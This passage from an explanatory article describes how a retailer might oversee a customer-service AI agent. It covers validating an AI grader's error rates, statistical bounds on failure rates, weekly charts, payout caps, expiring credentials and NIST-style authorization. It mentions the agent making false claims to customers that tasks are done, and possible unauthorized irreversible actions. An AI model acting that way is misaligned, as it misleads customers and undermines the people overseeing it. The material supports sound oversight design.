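The fewer false alarms the grader raises, the more of the 975 flags must be real failures, and the higher the agent's estimated failure rate. The retailer therefore has to measure the grader's error rates before it sees the quarter's results. Otherwise, a manager who disliked an estimate of 1.26% could lower it by relabeling borderline runs until the grader appeared to clear only 99% of good runs.

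The retailer needs to measure the grader's agreement with people separately for failures and for good runs, because overall agreement can be high even when the grader misses every failure. At a failure rate of 0.63%, a grader that approved every run would agree with people 99.4% of the time. That is higher than the agreement reported in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), where an AI grader agreed with people on 93% of 200 items.

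It also needs many good runs. If people label 1,000 of them and the grader wrongly flags ten, the true false-alarm rate could be from 0.48% to 1.83%. If the retailer has also tested the grader on 200 known failures, the formula from Lee and colleagues, which includes this uncertainty, gives an upper bound of about 1.3% on the agent's failure rate, and the agent fails. With 4,000 labeled good runs, the bound is 0.98%.

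The test in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar answer but starts from the 1% limit. It calculates the flagged share expected at that limit, 1.79%, and then lowers that figure to allow for uncertainty in both samples. With 4,000 good runs and 200 failures, the threshold is 1.52%, so the observed 1.5% only just passes.

Validation samples in published work are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a grader on 164 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. The grader correctly identified 61 of the 70 pairs that made a similar point and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94 as similar. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That range may be acceptable for measuring something common, but it is too wide for checking a limit of 1%.

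### When the grader's accuracy changes

A grader's error rates can change when the runs change, even if the grader stays the same. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three graders of web agents recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The analysis doesn't prove that length caused the drop.

Suppose the retailer's cases became longer and the grader cleared 98.5% of good runs instead of 99%. The grader would flag about 2.0% of all runs. If the retailer still assumed 99%, it would estimate a failure rate of 1.26% and might withdraw an agent whose true rate was still 0.63%.

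An AI grader can also flag failures that the automated gate doesn't count. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 simulated conversations, the gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects. A later check of 220 conversations helped explain the discrepancy. The grader had flagged a suspected bug in 125 of them, but the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The grader also had no category for errors in the shopping cart or in order confirmation, so it recorded 113 of 114 such errors under "brand voice".

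No correction formula can make up for a grader that never flags anything. If the retailer's grader flagged none of 65,000 runs, the formula would give a negative failure rate. The retailer should plant a few known failures each week and check that they reach the final count.

### A better use of human checks

People can check some of the current quarter's runs instead of relying on old error rates. Ameur and colleagues recommend choosing these runs at random, with known probabilities. In their test with four partly simulated agents, a fixed correction misstated one agent's success rate by 24.5 percentage points, while random human checks kept the error below 0.3 points.

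The retailer could have people check all 975 flagged runs and a random 3,025 of the 64,025 unflagged ones. They would expect to find about 329 real failures in the first group and four in the second. Each of those four represents about 21 unflagged runs, so the estimated failure rate is (329 + 4 × 21) / 65,000, or 0.64%. This calculation doesn't use the grader's error rates.

It also uses people's time better than the alternatives. The last column shows how often each method would wrongly fail an agent with a true failure rate of 0.63%.

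| Use of about 4,000 human checks | Typical upper bound | Wrongly fails the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the grader, then correct its count | 0.98% | about half the time |
| Grade random runs and ignore the grader | 0.87% | about 20% |
| Check every flagged run and a random sample of the rest | 0.81% | about 2% |

The one advantage of validating the grader is that the retailer can reuse the result in later quarters if the runs stay similar. The retailer still needs some validation to interpret the weekly chart, but the third method is clearly better for the renewal decision.

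The figures in the table hold only if reviewers make no mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues had two people separately label the same 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. If the retailer's reviewers missed one failure in five, the bound would rise from 0.81% to 1.01%, and the agent would fail. The retailer therefore decides to pay for two reviewers to read every run independently. Both would miss only one failure in 25, and the bound would be 0.84%.

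### False alarms across many charts

The retailer wants to track more than false claims. Suppose it charts eight kinds of failure for each of five kinds of case. These 40 charts produce 520 points over 13 weeks. With the usual limits of three standard deviations, the retailer should expect 1.4 false alarms a quarter even if nothing changes, and has a 75% chance of at least one.

In practice there would be more false alarms, because the normal curve fits small counts badly. A chart based on 500 runs a week, with 1.5% flagged, would cross its upper limit by chance about three times as often as the usual rule predicts. Calculating the limits from the exact binomial distribution corrects this.

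Widening every chart's limits to 3.9 standard deviations would reduce the chance of any false alarm in the quarter to 5%. But it would also reduce the main chart's chance of detecting a true failure rate of 1% in a given week from 12% to about 2%. Avoiding one or two unnecessary investigations does not justify that loss.

A better solution is to sort alarms by risk and respond to them differently, as Pazhayattil recommends. The retailer could choose the five charts that matter most and investigate every alarm on them. Together, those five have only a 16% chance of a false alarm in a quarter. For an alarm on one of the other 35, someone could read a few dozen runs and wait to see whether the next week's point is also outside the limits. Two false alarms in a row on the same chart would be very rare.

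A company with many agents has a similar problem at renewal. If 20 agents are all slightly over their limits and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the company will renew one of them on average. Ameur and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of agents, which would lower each agent's chance of passing by luck from 5% to 0.25%. This makes sense if one bad renewal would be very harmful. Otherwise it mostly causes more good agents to fail.

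### The failure too rare to measure

The retailer does not set a rate for unauthorized irreversible actions. Even if all 65,000 graded runs were free of them, the upper bound on their rate would be about 0.0046%. The agent handles 260,000 cases a quarter, so a rate at that bound would mean about 12 such actions a quarter, or 15 if the grader catches only 80% of them.

Permission limits do more good here. The system keeps the previous version of every record for 90 days so staff can undo an edit. Refunds can go only to the original card. The agent normally pays out about $950 an hour, and software caps its payouts at $3,000 an hour. If staff took four hours to notice a fault and shut the agent down, it could pay out no more than $12,000.

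A single confirmed, irreversible unauthorized action triggers a review. The retailer suspends the permission involved the same day, without waiting to see whether the action was a chance event, because the permission should have made it impossible. Changes of the kind that caused faults in deployed chatbots, such as a new model version, also trigger an assessment before the quarter ends.

The words "none known" give the retailer a reason not to look for violations. The envelope therefore requires software to compare every refund and edit with the agent's permissions, and any week without that comparison counts as a breach. Under a similar NIST rule for US federal computer systems, failure to maintain effective monitoring may be grounds for rescinding an approval.

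### The decision

The envelope names the retailer's head of customer protection as the one person who decides, with a deputy to cover absences. Neither runs the agent or earns a bonus from the money it saves.

| Decision | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The upper bound and the last four weeks' estimate are both below 1%, with no known unauthorized irreversible action | The agent continues for another quarter |
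| Narrow | The estimate is below 1% but the upper bound is not, or one kind of case explains the excess | Staff approve every refund and edit, or the agent stops handling that kind of case |
| Suspend | The estimate is above 1% and no single kind of case explains it | The agent stops at once and staff take over |
| Let lapse | Nobody has signed a decision by the expiry date | The agent can still answer questions but can't issue refunds or edit records |

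(An unauthorized irreversible action suspends the permission involved at any time. A high estimate for the last four weeks leads to narrowing or suspension in the same way as a high estimate for the quarter.)

The retailer enforces the lapse by giving the agent's payment and editing credentials an expiry date. If the renewal decision is late, the retailer can't use the agent for payments or edits, whereas a late Risk Report at Anthropic does not end a model's approval. The credentials expire on a weekday morning, when staff are available to take over.

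In this example, the upper bound is 0.84%, the last four weeks look like the rest, and the log contains no unauthorized irreversible action. The head of customer protection renews the approval for another quarter.

Suppose instead that people find a failure rate of 1.26%. When they separate the cases by kind, they find that the agent makes false claims in 4% of the cases that involve editing a record, which are a fifth of the total, and in 0.58% of the others. The retailer can remove the editing permission and keep the rest of the service if the remaining cases pass their own test. The retailer has to have defined the kinds of case beforehand, because with enough ways to divide the data, someone could always find a group to exclude and a remainder that passes.

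### What federal agencies do

US agencies have long made this kind of decision about their computer systems. Under NIST's framework, a named "authorizing official" accepts the risk of running a system and can attach conditions, such as fewer users or functions. The approval normally has a termination date, which the official can change at any time if concern about the system grows.

The alternative, ongoing authorization, replaces the termination date with scheduled and event-driven reviews. NIST lists possible events, including a new threat, a rise in the number of faults that monitoring finds, a significant change to the system, and a change of official. The new official has to review the evidence and sign before taking over responsibility, so an approval doesn't carry over automatically when the person who understood the reasons for it leaves.

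An agency can use ongoing authorization only after a complete initial review and with a monitoring program that is rigorous and frequent enough. For systems where a failure would do moderate or serious harm, someone independent must produce and analyze the evidence. Much of the monitoring must also be automatic. If the program cannot fully support ongoing authorization, the agency can set a maximum authorization period.

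By that standard, the retailer should keep its fixed expiry date. Its automated grader cannot show that the agent is within its limit without thousands of human checks, and its weekly chart could miss a breach for months. NIST also allows an agency to move one part of a system at a time to ongoing authorization, starting with low-risk systems. The retailer could move question answering to ongoing authorization and keep the expiry date for refunds and edits.

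Under one federal rule, if an official denies authorization to a system already in use, all its activity stops. The framework reserves denial for cases where nobody can immediately reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The rule is still too blunt for the retailer, which can switch off many of a customer-service agent's functions separately.

### The cost of reviewing and the cost of stopping

If two people each read all 4,000 runs at five minutes a run, the review would take about 670 hours a quarter, roughly the work of one and a half full-time employees. At a failure rate of 0.63%, the agent misleads about 127 customers a week. If the rate doubled, a review that caught the increase could prevent the agent from misleading another 127 customers a week. A business with 500 cases a week could not justify the same review, and would do better to have staff approve every refund and edit.

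Less visibly, reviews can also lead people to evade them or put off useful changes. In 2009, when NIST was revising an earlier version of its framework, Walter Houser commented that some agencies avoided reauthorization by treating no change as significant, and that others might delay valuable upgrades (OWASP, *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F*, 2009). The retailer's staff could put off a fix to the agent's instructions because it would require new tests. NIST now tells agencies to reassess only the controls that a change affects and to reuse earlier results where possible. The retailer could do the same for small changes and keep the full set of checks at the end of the quarter.

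Stopping the agent would cost far more than reviewing it. If an employee needed ten minutes for each case, replacing the agent completely would take about 95 people. Few retailers would have that many available, and managers who know this will be tempted to renew the agent regardless of the evidence. Narrowing the agent's permissions so that employees must approve refunds and edits would cost much less. If refunds and edits each arise in a fifth of cases and an approval takes two minutes, about eight people could handle all the approvals.

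The retailer may also need staff for legal reasons. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from January 1, businesses must try to get customers stuck with a chatbot through to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. If the retailer suspended its agent without enough staff, most of its customers would have to wait for a callback.

Staff could always handle a random 2% of cases, which would take about two people. Those two would stay familiar with the work and could train others during a suspension. The retailer could also measure how often staff tell customers that something is done when it isn't. If the staff rate is 2%, suspending an agent whose rate is 1.3% would leave customers worse off, and the retailer would need to reconsider its limit before the next renewal.
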